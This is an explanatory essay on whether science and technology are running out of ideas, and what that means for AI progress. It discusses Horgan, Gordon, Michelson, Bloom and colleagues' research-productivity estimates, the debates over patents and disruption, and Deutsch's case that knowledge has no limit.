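# Is AI progress limited by a shortage of ideas? Deutsch, Wilczek and the claim that discovery is running out

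## What it means to run out of ideas, and who says it has happened

Whether science and technology are running out of ideas is a question in both the history of science and the economics of growth. Some writers hold that researchers have already made the largest discoveries, while others hold that plenty remain but each takes more resources to make than the last. A shortage of ideas may slow AI research, and AI systems that could do research might relieve a shortage in other fields. The physicists David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate, have separately argued, on different grounds, that ideas are not exhausted. Their arguments are hard to understand without a clear view of the position they oppose.

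### Three claims

The *exhaustion claim* is that the important ideas are finite in number and that people have already found most of them. For example, explorers have mapped the continents and oceans, and nobody expects to find another continent. In *The Final Frontier*, the science journalist John Horgan compares all of science to this kind of exploration.

The *rising-effort claim* is that ideas remain but each takes more research effort to find than the last. Galileo made his name with balls, inclined planes and a low-powered telescope. Jason Crawford's *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"* compares these tools with the Large Hadron Collider and the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO, which employ thousands of researchers and cost hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

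The *missing-idea claim* is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs a specific insight that nobody has yet had, so more computing power alone will not produce it. AGI here means AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, though Deutsch uses the term more strictly, for a system that can create new explanations. Erik Larson's book *The Myth of AI* is an example of the claim. Larson calls the use of deep learning (the training of many-layered artificial neural networks) to play games a dead end on the way to AGI, and he expects disillusionment unless the field finds some "radical conceptual innovation".

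None of these claims implies another. Discoveries can get harder to make without ever running out. There are infinitely many prime numbers, for example, but finding ever larger ones takes ever more computing. A supply can also run out with no rise in effort, as when someone turns over a pack of cards one at a time and the last card is as easy to turn as the first. If AI lacks an insight, one person might find it with little effort even while research on drugs or computer chips gets more expensive every year. Or physics might be finished and AI might need no new idea, if present methods and larger computers are enough. Anyone who holds the missing-idea claim must grant that at least one important idea is still to be found, which fits poorly with the more sweeping versions of the exhaustion claim.

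Writers on the subject often shift from one claim to another without noticing. For example, Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors measured the rising cost of research in several industries, and people cite their work as though it showed that ideas had nearly run out.

### Ideas and economic growth

Economists use "idea" to mean a recipe or design, such as a drug formula or chip layout, that everyone can use at once. If one person eats a loaf of bread, nobody else can, so economists call the loaf *rival*. The recipe is *non-rival* because a second baker can use it without taking anything away from the first.

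Paul Romer built a theory of growth on the non-rivalry of ideas in a 1990 paper that later won him a Nobel prize. According to Crawford, earlier economists who tried to include private research in their models faced a dilemma. If technology was a public good, free to all, firms had no reason to pay for it. If it was a private good, it looked like one more kind of capital, which could not explain rising living standards. Romer separated two properties that the words "public" and "private" run together. Whether a good is rival, meaning that one person's use prevents another's, depends on what is physically possible. Whether it is *excludable*, meaning that its owner can keep others from using it, depends partly on law. Ideas are non-rival by nature, but patents make them partly excludable, so a firm can profit from an idea that any number of people can use without wearing it out.

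Long-run growth depends on ideas because the other inputs give out. A worker with ten machine tools can still operate only one at a time, so at some point more machines of the same kind are not worth their upkeep. Economists write output as

Y = A × F(K, L),

where K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. Double K and L by building a second factory with a second workforce, and output Y doubles, but output per worker stays where it was. Double A as well and output doubles again, this time with no extra workers to share it. Romer put the same point in terms of population. A stock R of land or copper, divided among N people, comes to R/N each, which falls as N rises. A stock of ideas A comes to A each, whatever N is, and a larger population can add to it.

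Economists call A *total factor productivity* (TFP). It is the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital used do not account for, and economists take it as a measure of technology. Nobody observes TFP directly. Robert Solow first calculated its growth in the 1950s by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from the growth of output. He found that American TFP had almost doubled between 1909 and 1949. Output per worker had more than doubled over those years, while capital per worker had risen by only about 30%. The remainder is a rough measure of technology, since it also includes improvements in business organisation and the allocation of capital.

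Non-rivalry also means that rediscovering an idea adds nothing, since everyone can already use it. A farm can sell a fresh crop of wheat every year, but steady growth needs *new* ideas every year, and if they stopped coming, TFP would level off. This is why people are interested in *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the economy or the pace of science on the scale of the industrial revolution. One way it might do so is by producing ideas itself. A system that did enough of the work of research, and little else, could perhaps be transformative without being AGI.

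### Horgan's case that the great discoveries are over

Horgan made the best-known case for the exhaustion claim in his book *The End of Science* (1996). A year later he restated it and replied to ten objections in *Why I Think Science Is Ending* (Horgan, 1997), an essay for the website Edge. His argument starts from the view that scientists discover things that already exist, such as atoms, galaxies and the double helix, rather than inventing them as composers invent music. He thinks the scientific picture of the world, from quarks to the big bang and natural selection, is essentially true, and he expects it to still hold in a thousand years. He rejects the view, which he traces to the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, that every scientific framework must eventually give way to another. He concedes that science could go on forever if it were as changeable as art.

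It follows that nobody can make a great discovery twice. In Scientific American's *Facing the End of Science*, Horgan quotes the biologist Bentley Glass, who told him in 1994 that anything as comprehensive as Darwin's or Mendel's work would not come easily again: "After all, these have been discovered!" Horgan judges a theory's greatness by how widely it applies in space and time. As far as anyone knows, quantum mechanics and general relativity have applied throughout the universe since it began. Evolution by natural selection applies only to life on Earth, so it is technically less fundamental, though Horgan thinks it may mean more to us.

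Horgan sorts the remaining open questions into two groups. Most of those that scientists can answer are about details, such as when our ancestors began to walk upright. He argues that the deep ones, such as why the big bang happened and how likely life was to arise, are out of reach. Answering them statistically would require more than one case, and we have only one universe and one history of life.

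Past success is for Horgan much the greatest barrier to further discoveries of this size, but he adds limits of other kinds:

- Social and economic limits include political hostility and, above all, governments that will not pay.
- Physical limits include the speed of light and the uncertainty that quantum mechanics puts on measurement. They also include plain size: to probe the "strings" of string theory directly, Horgan writes, would take a particle accelerator 1,000 light years around.
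- The cognitive limit is that natural selection shaped the human mind for breeding, with no regard to whether it could find the deep truths of nature.

He concludes that further research may bring "no more great revelations or revolutions but only incremental returns". Scientists who want more will drift into what he calls *ironic science*, untestable speculation that resembles philosophy or literary criticism. String theory is his chief example.

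Horgan's thesis is narrower than its title because it is about pure science. He grants that applied science has much further to go, though he thinks its limits are becoming apparent too, citing fifty years of disappointment with nuclear fusion. Most of what economists call ideas are applied, so TFP could keep rising for a very long time even if Horgan is right about physics.

Even for pure science, the comparison with geography is weak. Surveyors can say how much of the Earth is left to map because they know its total area, but nobody knows how many laws of nature there are. Newton's law of gravitation can be discovered only once, but we can't infer from that how many others there are. Horgan concludes that little is missing because present theories fit what people have observed so well, yet a theory can fit every observation so far and still fail where nobody has looked.

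Horgan's conclusion also depends heavily on his definition of "fundamental". If a theory holds everywhere and always, no later discovery can exceed its scope, so any will look like a detail by comparison. The insect biologist Thomas Eisner made roughly this complaint to Horgan at a public panel in November 1996. Horgan reports in *Was I Wrong about "The End of Science"?* that Eisner liked *The End of Science* and set it for his graduate students, but thought it equated science with the search for great universal truths. Biologists find things such as bat echolocation that apply to only a few species, and Eisner saw no prospect of such discoveries running out. Wilczek goes further in his reply to Horgan, holding that most of what the known laws allow is still unexplored.

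### Gordon and the inventions that could happen only once

The economist Robert Gordon makes a parallel argument about technology that bears more directly on growth. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), he divides the last 250 years into three industrial revolutions. Steam, cotton spinning and railways came between 1750 and 1830. Electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water with indoor plumbing came between 1870 and 1900. Computers, and later the web and mobile phones, began arriving around 1960. He credits the second revolution with fast productivity growth from 1890 to 1972, and computers with only a short revival from 1996 to 2004.

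The paper centres on a list of changes that could happen only once. In 1885 the average North Carolina housewife walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water. Piped water ended that work, and no later invention can end it again. Until 1830 people and goods travelled at the speed of "the hoof and the sail". Speeds then rose until the Boeing 707 of 1958 and have not risen since. Central heating and air conditioning brought rooms to an even temperature all year. *The end of economic growth* (Gordon, 2016), an extract from his later book, extends the point to the whole century after the American Civil War, a period that freed people from manual drudgery, darkness and isolation.

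Gordon tracks income per head in the leading economy, first Britain and then the United States. It took five centuries to double before 1800 and one century to double after. It doubled in the 28 years from 1929 to 1957, and again in the 31 years to 1988. Gordon suggests that the next doubling, starting from 2007, may take about a century. But that estimate comes from a smooth curve he drew down to 0.2% growth a year by 2100, and he calls the exercise a "provocative fantasy".

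Gordon expects innovation to continue, though more slowly than before, but he attributes much of the slowdown he expects in economic growth to six "headwinds": demography, education, inequality, globalisation, energy and the environment, and debt. He argues that these would cut American growth to half or less of its historical 1.9% a year even if innovation kept up the pace of the two decades before 2007. His forecast could therefore come true without a shortage of ideas. The paper also covers only the United States, and he judged the computer revolution by the devices of 2012.

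Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute and writes about the history of technology, rejects the "only once" argument because every invention, by definition, happens only once. That was as true of the wheel as of the light bulb, so it cannot be what sets the years from 1870 to 1970 apart. He adds that there will be things to invent as long as people have unmet desires or fall ill and die.

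Crawford is right about the slogan, but I doubt that it is the best version of Gordon's argument. A better version is that some benefits have a ceiling. Once nobody carries water by hand, there is no more of that work to remove, and a room at a comfortable temperature cannot become much more comfortable. On this reading, a century of invention used up several large improvements in ordinary life, and later inventors had to look elsewhere. We cannot tell from a list of needs already met whether equally large improvements remain. That depends on the needs people still have, and disease and ageing are obvious candidates. Travel speed is a doubtful example of a ceiling. Gordon notes that airliners now fly slower than in 1958 to save fuel, which suggests that the limit is the cost of going faster rather than a lack of ideas.

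Crawford concedes that the pace of invention is less certain than its continuation. Improvements might keep coming but get harder to achieve. That is a separate claim from running out of ideas, and it needs a different kind of evidence.

### Michelson's sixth decimal place

People who hear Horgan's thesis nearly always reply that physicists thought the same a hundred years ago, just before relativity and quantum mechanics. They usually cite a remark by Albert Michelson, the American physicist famous for his measurements of light. He made it in a July 1894 address at the dedication of the University of Chicago's new physics laboratory.

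Michelson was more careful than the legend suggests. In *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, he began by warning that it is "never safe to affirm" that physics has no more marvels in store. He then said it was probable that "most of the grand underlying principles have now been firmly established", and he expected later progress to come chiefly from applying them rigorously. He added that an unnamed "eminent physicist" had said that the future truths of physics were to be looked for in the sixth place of decimals.

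People often quote a much blunter sentence in its place: "The more important fundamental laws and facts of physical science have all been discovered". Michelson wrote that too, but in his book *Light Waves and Their Uses* (1903), based on lectures he gave in 1899. He went on to say that most laws show apparent exceptions when experimenters push them to extremes, and that studying these exceptions leads to new facts and laws. He was defending precise measurement as a way to make discoveries, and his examples included the planet that astronomers found through small irregularities in the motion of Uranus and a new element that Lord Rayleigh found through a small anomaly in the weight of nitrogen.

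Robert Millikan, who was in the audience, wrote in *Biographical Memoir of Albert Abraham Michelson* (1938) that he thought the eminent physicist was Lord Kelvin, and that Michelson afterwards "upbraided himself unmercifully" for having used the words. Millikan was writing more than forty years later, and he was not certain. Kelvin is also credited with a stronger statement, that there is nothing new to be discovered in physics, but neither the quotations website Today in Science History nor Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson could find an original source. Passon, in *Kelvin clouds*, checked thirteen popular and textbook accounts of a lecture Kelvin did give, on the unsolved problems of physics, and found all of them inaccurate in some way.

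Michelson's prediction was hedged, but it failed. He was wrong that most of the basic principles of physics were already established, though right that discoveries would come from very precise measurement. In a 1927 book, excerpted in Today in Science History's *A.A. Michelson Quotes*, he himself listed the successes of general relativity. The first was its explanation of a drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 seconds of arc *per century*, a tiny discrepancy that had required a new theory of gravity.

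The episode does show that a leading expert's sense that the foundations are complete is weak evidence that they are. Michelson knew the physics of his day as well as almost anyone, yet he did not foresee the discoveries that came within a few years. Horgan's confidence rests partly on the same sort of judgement, that the present picture is broadly right and nothing large is missing, so the episode counts against him.

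The failure of earlier predictions does not show that every such prediction must fail. If science does have an end, people may well announce it too early several times before someone gets it right. Horgan also objects to the reply's assumption that science will keep advancing quickly because it has done so until now. Modern science is only a few hundred years old, and its rapid progress may be a passing episode. That seems fair to me, but so short a record can't prove that progress is ending either. His stronger point is that late-nineteenth-century physicists were less complacent than they appear in the story, since they were still arguing about whether atoms exist. He also says that the companion story, of a patent official who resigned because everything had been invented, is false.

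### Horgan's later doubts

Horgan has returned to the thesis many times, with varying confidence. Ten years after the book, he conceded in *The Final Frontier* that he "could simply be wrong". For the 2015 edition he took nothing back, but he admitted that the discovery in the late 1990s that the universe's expansion is accelerating came closest to a counterexample. In 2002 he bet the physicist Michio Kaku $1,000 that no one would win a Nobel Prize for a unified theory of physics by 2020, and Horgan won. The outcome supports his scepticism about string theory, but it is a much weaker test of whether science has any great discoveries left, since eighteen years is not long to wait for one.

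Horgan's most serious doubt came from studying quantum mechanics with the mathematics, which he began in 2020. In *My Doubts about The End of Science*, Horgan (2023) says this made him question a key premise of his book, that science has given us an accurate map of reality. Experts cannot agree on what quantum theory implies about matter, space or time. In the 1990s he had called the theory a firm foundation, but now physics looked to him like a house of cards, "ripe for revolution". If the map is wrong in some basic way, then the great discoveries are not all behind us, and the claim that each can happen only once is no longer a strong reason to think science is ending.

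Horgan has not given up the thesis. Horgan (2025), in *The End of Physics?*, hopes that quantum computers might restart the exchange between theory and experiment that drove physics in the early twentieth century, but he sticks "reluctantly" to his prediction that physics will never explain why we exist. That is a much weaker claim than that no more revolutions will come. Three months later, Horgan (2026), in *Epstein and The End of "Pure" Science*, says that his book was not gloomy enough and that applied science also seems to be losing momentum. He admits that he did not foresee ChatGPT, but he doubts that AI will bring real breakthroughs, because his students rely on it too heavily and scientists use it to turn out poor papers faster. Both may be true, but neither is much evidence of what the best systems can discover.

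The evidence he now cites for the slowdown also differs in kind from the book's main argument. He points to a 2023 study which found that papers and patents have become less likely to break with earlier work, and to other studies of falling scientific productivity. These trends could arise because the great discoveries have already been made, but they could equally arise because new ones are harder to reach or because scientists now work under worse incentives.

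## How the rising cost of ideas is measured

Economists measure the cost of ideas by comparing how fast a technology improves with how much research goes into improving it. In the best-known attempt, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that research effort was rising in almost every area they examined while the return on it was falling. They set out the calculations at length in a 2017 working paper.

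### Growth divided by researchers

They calculate *research productivity*, the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. For the growth rate, they choose a measure of the technology, such as bushels of corn per acre, and work out its yearly percentage growth. For the number of *effective researchers*, they divide the money spent on research into that technology by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. If such men earn $50,000 a year, an annual budget of $50 million comes to 1,000 effective researchers, the number it could hire if it paid for nothing else.

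Bloom and colleagues adjust research spending by a wage rather than a price index. Wages rise as technology improves, so a team of constant size costs more each year even after inflation. Correcting only for inflation would make the team seem to grow and its productivity seem to fall when nothing about its work had changed. Using a wage also allows for differences in talent. If laboratories hire the best people first, later recruits earn less and so count for less.

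Many models of economic growth assume that research productivity is constant, so that a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing at the same percentage rate for ever. Moore's law offers a clean test. It is the regularity that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of about 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues treat that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014 and find that the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold over the same years. Setting the 1971 number at 1, research productivity was

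- 35 ÷ 1 = 35 in 1971, and
- 35 ÷ 18 ≈ 1.9 in 2014.

Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18 in 43 years. The average rate of decline is (ln 18) ÷ 43, or about 6.7% a year. (The working paper gives 6.8%, because the unrounded factor is slightly above 18.) At that pace, productivity halves about every ten years. If it had stayed at its 1971 level, chip density would have been growing 18 times as fast by 2014.

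The figure of 18 depends on which research is counted. Chip companies also do research unrelated to fitting more transistors on a chip, and when Bloom and colleagues weight each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, the factor drops to 8. A broader measure gives 26. Their January 2017 draft put it at 75. Research productivity falls by all of these measures, but how far it falls is much less certain.

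### Crops, medicine, firms and the whole economy

The yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat in the United States roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year. Research on better corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, and because corn yields also grew more slowly by the end, research productivity fell by a factor of 52. If research on pesticides and herbicides is included, effort rose only about fivefold and productivity fell by a factor of 12. Cotton is an exception, because its research productivity rose slightly on this broader count.

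For medicine, Bloom and colleagues estimate the years of life saved by progress against a disease. They multiply the share of deaths the disease causes by the years of life a victim typically loses and by the percentage fall in its death rate. They measure research effort by counting either all scientific publications or only those that report clinical trials. In 1985 each published cancer trial corresponded to more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006 the figure had fallen to just over one. But cancer research had become more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so the result depends on the starting year. Counting all publications, productivity fell by a factor of only 1.2 from 1975 to 2006. Publications are also a doubtful measure of effort, since scientists who split their work into more papers would appear to be doing more research.

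Case studies may be unrepresentative, so Bloom and colleagues also examined publicly traded American companies. They took growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker as a sign of new ideas and compared it with each firm's research spending, decade by decade. Research productivity fell by about 9% a year on average, though it rose in 12% to 22% of firms, depending on the sample. This is the weakest part of the evidence, since firms can grow by entering a new market and shrink because a rival improves. A large company would also struggle to maintain its early growth rate, however inventive it was.

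For the American economy as a whole, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses growth in total factor productivity (TFP) as the output of research. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while TFP growth fell by a little under half, so research productivity, or TFP growth per unit of research effort, fell by a factor of 41. It halved about every 13 years.

| Area | Period | Change in research productivity per year | Years to halve |
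|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 11 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | (rising) |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | −7.2% | 10 |
| Listed firms, by sales | three decades | −11.1% | 6 |

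The national figures and the case studies each answer an objection to the other. Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, pointed out in 1995 that American research had grown enormously without any rise in the economic growth rate. Other economists replied that a larger economy has more kinds of product, so the number of researchers working on each product might not have changed. The studies of chips and crops answer this objection by showing that research productivity fell within single product lines. Those studies could miss progress that comes from opening new lines, as when electricity followed steam, but the national figures include it. Bloom and colleagues admit that all the extra research might have gone into refining old products while a constant number of people kept inventing new ones as productively as before. They think this unlikely, since it is hard to see why a growing population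 would never put more people to work on new products.

Other researchers have found similar trends elsewhere. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, reviews a study of firms in Germany and China which found that research productivity fell in both countries, much more steeply in China. He also describes a 2020 thesis on machine learning by Tamay Besiroglu, which found that the number of computer vision researchers rose about tenfold while progress on standard tests did not visibly speed up. Results for information services in five rich countries are mixed. In Germany, for example, research productivity in that sector was higher in 2006–2015 than in the decade before.

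### The idea production function

An *idea production function* is an equation that gives the growth of technology from research effort and the level of technology already reached. A common form is

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β).

A is the level of technology and S is the effective number of researchers. The constant α sets the overall scale. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much progress increases when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is below 1, they make less than twice as much, for example because some of them make the same discovery. With λ at 0.75, doubling the researchers raises progress by only 68%.

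The exponent β (beta) describes how past progress affects future progress. If β is 0, the next 1% improvement is as easy as the last one, which is the assumption Bloom and colleagues set out to test. If β is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder. Economists call this the *fishing-out effect*, after a pond where anglers have already caught the easiest fish.

Bloom and colleagues set λ at 1 for their main results, since a lower value would shrink the measured decline without removing it. Research productivity is then α × A^(−β), which falls β times as fast as A grows. They estimate β by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which technology grows. This gives about 0.2 for chips (6.8 ÷ 35) and 3.4 for the whole economy.

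Chip density doubled more than 21 times between 1971 and 2014, and these estimates imply that each doubling raised the number of researchers needed to keep the same pace by only about 14%. For the economy as a whole, a doubling of TFP would require more than ten times as many researchers, since 2 to the power 3.4 is 10.6. So ideas about chips have become harder to find only slowly, relative to the progress made. Research productivity in the industry fell quickly because chips improved so quickly, and companies kept paying for more research because better chips were worth so much.

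The function also shows how growth can stay steady while research productivity falls. The growth rate of A is constant as long as S^λ rises as fast as A^β, which requires

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of S.

American research effort grew by 4.3% a year. With λ at 1 and β at 3.4, that would sustain TFP growth of about 1.3% a year, close to the average of about 1.5% that Bloom and colleagues use. The ratio λ ÷ β is called the *returns to research*, or r, and it matters a good deal in forecasts of AI progress. It is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The value of r is about 0.3 for the whole economy on these figures, and 5 for chips.

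If research effort stopped growing, technology would keep improving without any ceiling, but more and more slowly. Suppose TFP is growing by 1.5% a year when the number of researchers levels off for good. With β at 3.4, the growth rate after t years is 1.5% ÷ (1 + 0.051t). It would halve in about 20 years and fall to 0.25% after a century. By then TFP would be 1.7 times its starting level, against 4.5 times if growth had continued at 1.5%.

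Growth can therefore continue even as ideas become harder to find, as *Draft for comment*, an essay written for Crawford's Roots of Progress website, also argues. But it then depends on a research workforce that keeps expanding, and the number of human researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever, because the share of people who do research cannot exceed 100%. Bloom and colleagues suggest that slower growth in research may already have contributed to weak productivity growth in the fifteen years before they wrote.

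A positive β is not evidence of why research has become less productive. Fishing out is one possible reason, and the *burden of knowledge* is another. The economist Ben Jones found in 2009 that inventors were older when they first patented something and worked in larger teams, and he argued that people must learn more and more before they can add anything new. In that case, good ideas may be as plentiful as ever, but people need more knowledge to find them. Bloom and colleagues mention a third possibility, that established firms have turned to defensive research to protect their market position, which would lower measured productivity without changing the supply of ideas.

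### Why expect constant percentage growth?

The method defines an idea as anything that raises technology by a fixed *percentage*. In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, the economist Brad DeLong accepted the arithmetic but asked why a fixed percentage should be the benchmark. He was also not surprised that each innovation adds less to the well-being of people who are already much richer.

Clancy illustrates the worry with cooks who invent one new recipe a year. Their collection grows by 10% a year when they have 10 recipes, but by only 1% when they have 100. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, the cooks have become a tenth as productive, though each new recipe still takes them a year. Bloom and colleagues largely concede the point, calling their definition a convenience and writing that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

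How much this matters depends on β. In Clancy's example of the cooks, β equals 1 because the same effort always adds the same absolute amount. If β is between 0 and 1, as it is for chips, each researcher adds more in absolute terms than before, even though the percentage gain per researcher falls. The number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold, so each researcher was adding far more transistors by the end. If progress were measured in transistors rather than doublings, it would seem to have become much easier.

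DeLong's question matters much less for the other main results, because β is well above 1 for both corn and the whole economy. At 1.5% a year, TFP roughly triples in 75 years. Since its growth rate also fell, the absolute gain each year has less than tripled since the 1930s, while research effort has risen 23-fold. Each researcher therefore adds less, whether gains are measured in absolute or percentage terms.

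A better reason than convenience for using the percentage benchmark is that researchers use equipment as well as their own time, and the equipment improves as the economy does. Suppose that each unit of real research spending, R, adds the same absolute amount to technology, A, as in the recipe example. If a country spends a fixed share of its output on research, R rises in proportion to output, which rises in proportion to A times the number of workers. The yearly gain in A is then proportional to A, so technology grows by a constant percentage even with a constant workforce. Similarly, a cook who might invent one recipe a year in an unchanging kitchen should invent more if the kitchen keeps getting better. Clancy points out that this prediction fails in the data. Researchers today have far better tools than those of the 1930s, but the tools have not made up for whatever has made progress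 harder.

Another criticism is that the case studies measure only some of researchers' goals. Plant breeders also want crops that survive drought or need less pesticide, and yields do not fully reflect such gains. Clancy accepts this but doubts that it can explain such a large fall in measured productivity. Research on corn rose between 6-fold and 20-fold, so the share aimed at yields would have had to fall by 83% to 95% for productivity to stay the same.

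### Patents and the growth of firms

Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from growth rather than observing ideas directly. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, an essay posted on an online forum, compares this to studying a car that burns more and more fuel while its speed rises at a constant rate. This could mean that acceleration gets harder to find as speed increases, but it could also mean that the car is climbing a steepening hill.

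Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, use patents as a direct count of ideas to try to separate how research produces ideas from how ideas produce growth. They followed the patenting of all American firms for 45 years. The average number of patents per unit of research has risen, and a given percentage increase in research goes with at least as large a percentage increase in patents as it used to. Firms whose patenting grows faster still see faster growth in output per worker, and the strength of that link has been fairly steady. However, the part of firms' growth that patents do not account for has declined.

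According to the magazine Asterisk, the 2025 version of the study found that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending rose by about 50% after 1977, although the ratio varies too much to be sure that it rose at all. Breakthrough patents per dollar of research tripled. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which suggests that other inventors built on it. Asterisk concludes that markets are at fault. New seeds, for example, do not raise yields unless farmers plant them, and there is evidence that less productive American firms have been gaining market share from more productive ones.

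This explanation may account for much of the slowdown in productivity growth since the 1970s, but it fits the chip data badly. The number of transistors on a chip is a technical measurement, and a failure of competition between firms can't easily explain why keeping that number doubling on schedule takes 18 times as much research. The slowdown is also small compared with the rise in research. TFP growth fell by less than half, and the larger puzzle is why 23 times as much research effort did not raise it.

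Patents are also an imperfect count of ideas. A company may file them to block competitors, and changes in law or legal practice can raise the number without more invention. Fort and colleagues partly address this objection by checking for breakthroughs, which they identify by their influence on later inventions. But they also found that stock market investors now value the average patent less. Asterisk interprets this as a sign that good inventions earn less than they used to, but it could equally mean that the inventions themselves are less valuable.

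The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Fort and colleagues found a link between the *growth* of a firm's patenting and the growth of its output per worker. Taken at face value, this means a firm must file more and more patents to keep growing steadily. If patents rise roughly in proportion to research, it must also do more and more research, which is close to what Bloom and colleagues found. New inventions may be no harder to produce than before, but it takes a growing number of them to keep raising output by the same percentage.

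### Whether papers have become less disruptive

Growth figures and patents reveal little about basic science, Horgan's subject. He now cites, among other evidence, *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), in which Park, Leahey and Funk used citations to judge whether a piece of work made its predecessors obsolete. They reasoned that later authors cite a truly new departure and stop citing what came before it, but cite a paper alongside its predecessors when it only strengthens an existing line of research.

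Their measure is the *CD index*. For each paper, they score every later work that cites the paper or any of its references. A later work scores +1 if it cites the paper but none of its references, −1 if it cites the paper and at least one of its references, and 0 if it cites only the references. The index is the average of these scores five years after publication, so it runs from −1 to 1. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper, which used known theorems to develop a method for calculating electronic structure and led to a Nobel prize, scores −0.22.

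Park and colleagues applied the index to 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010. The average score for papers fell from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. The average for drug and medical patents fell from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010. The decline also appeared in four other collections of papers, in leading journals, and among Nobel-winning discoveries.

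*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) attributes the decline to faults in the data. If a database has lost a paper's reference list, later works cannot be recorded as citing its sources, so each one that cites the paper scores +1, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 regardless of its content. If 36% of the papers from some year had no recorded references and the rest averaged zero, the average for the year would be 0.36. If databases then became more complete, the average would fall with no change in how scientists work. Longer reference lists also lower the average, because they give later authors more chances to cite one of a paper's sources. Park and colleagues report that the decline remains after they adjust for changes in citation habits, but its true size is disputed.

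They also offer evidence that does not rely on citations. The share of distinct words in paper titles has fallen, and verbs such as "produce" and "determine" have given way to "improve" and "enhance". The change in verbs is suggestive, but the fall in distinct words is less so, because their share tends to shrink in any large body of text as more text is added.

Even if the index is sound, it gives little support to the idea that discoveries are running out. The number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed almost constant, and the average score fell because the total number of publications grew so much. Park and colleagues doubt that scientists have used up the easy discoveries, since it would be odd for every field to run out of them at about the same rate. They suspect instead that researchers now draw on a narrower range of earlier work. The similarity between fields is weak evidence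 for their explanation, though, because a change in databases or citation habits would also affect all fields at once.

### Rising effort and the other two claims

The data support a specific version of the rising-effort claim, that it has taken more and more research to keep technologies improving by the same percentage each year. The evidence is strong for corn and for the American economy as a whole, where each researcher also adds less in absolute terms. It is weaker for chips, where the answer depends on whether one counts transistors or doublings. It is weaker still for patents, which firms produce at least as easily as they did in the 1970s.

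The figures give much less support to the exhaustion claim. Chip density and crop yields kept growing throughout the periods studied, whereas we would expect progress to dwindle towards nothing, however much people spent on it, if nearly all the important ideas had been found. The figures cannot rule out a distant limit, since costs would also rise as a field approached one. They have no bearing on the missing-idea claim, because a growth rate averages over thousands of improvements and cannot be used to tell whether one particular insight is absent.

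## Deutsch's argument that knowledge has no limit

Growth figures cannot show whether discovery has a distant limit. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch instead argues from the nature of explanation and the laws of physics that it has none. His title refers to the possibility that knowledge will grow without limit, not a prediction that it will. The Marginalian (2011) quotes his introduction: "although progress has no necessary end, it does have a necessary beginning". He dates the current period of progress to the Enlightenment, when people began to open their ideas to criticism instead of protecting them.

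The argument is spread over the whole book, with much of it in the chapters "Optimism" and "The Beginning". It comes down to five steps:

1. People create knowledge by guessing at explanations and then criticising the guesses.
2. A good explanation reaches beyond the problem that its author meant to solve.
3. The laws of nature either forbid a physical transformation or allow it, and people can achieve whatever the laws allow once they know how.
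4. Human beings are *universal explainers*, able to create any explanation that can be created.
5. Every solution exposes new problems, so there is always something left to explain.

Deutsch argues for steps 1 to 4, though step 4 also needs a large assumption. He acknowledges that step 5 is a guess, and the case against the exhaustion claim depends on that step more than on any other.

### Guesses and good explanations

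Deutsch takes step 1 from the philosopher Karl Popper. Both reject *empiricism*, the doctrine that we derive our theories from the evidence of our senses. Stars look like cold dots in the night sky, but astronomers know that they are white-hot nuclear furnaces an enormous distance away. Nobody could learn this from a star's appearance alone, so somebody had to guess it and others had to look for faults in the guess. Observation still matters, but mainly "to choose between theories that have already been guessed", a line Nat Eliason quotes in his notes on *The Beginning of Infinity*.

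A *good explanation* is one that is hard to change while still accounting for the facts. Deutsch gives an example of a bad one in *David Deutsch* (2023), an episode of the podcast Naval. Someone calculates from the Bible that the world will end on a Tuesday. Another reader gets Wednesday, and neither can explain why anyone should prefer his interpretation. Newton's law of gravity is much harder to adjust. Under this law, the force between two bodies falls with the square of the distance between them. If the exponent were 2.1 instead of 2, a planet's oval orbit would rotate by about 20 degrees on every circuit of the sun, and astronomers would have noticed.

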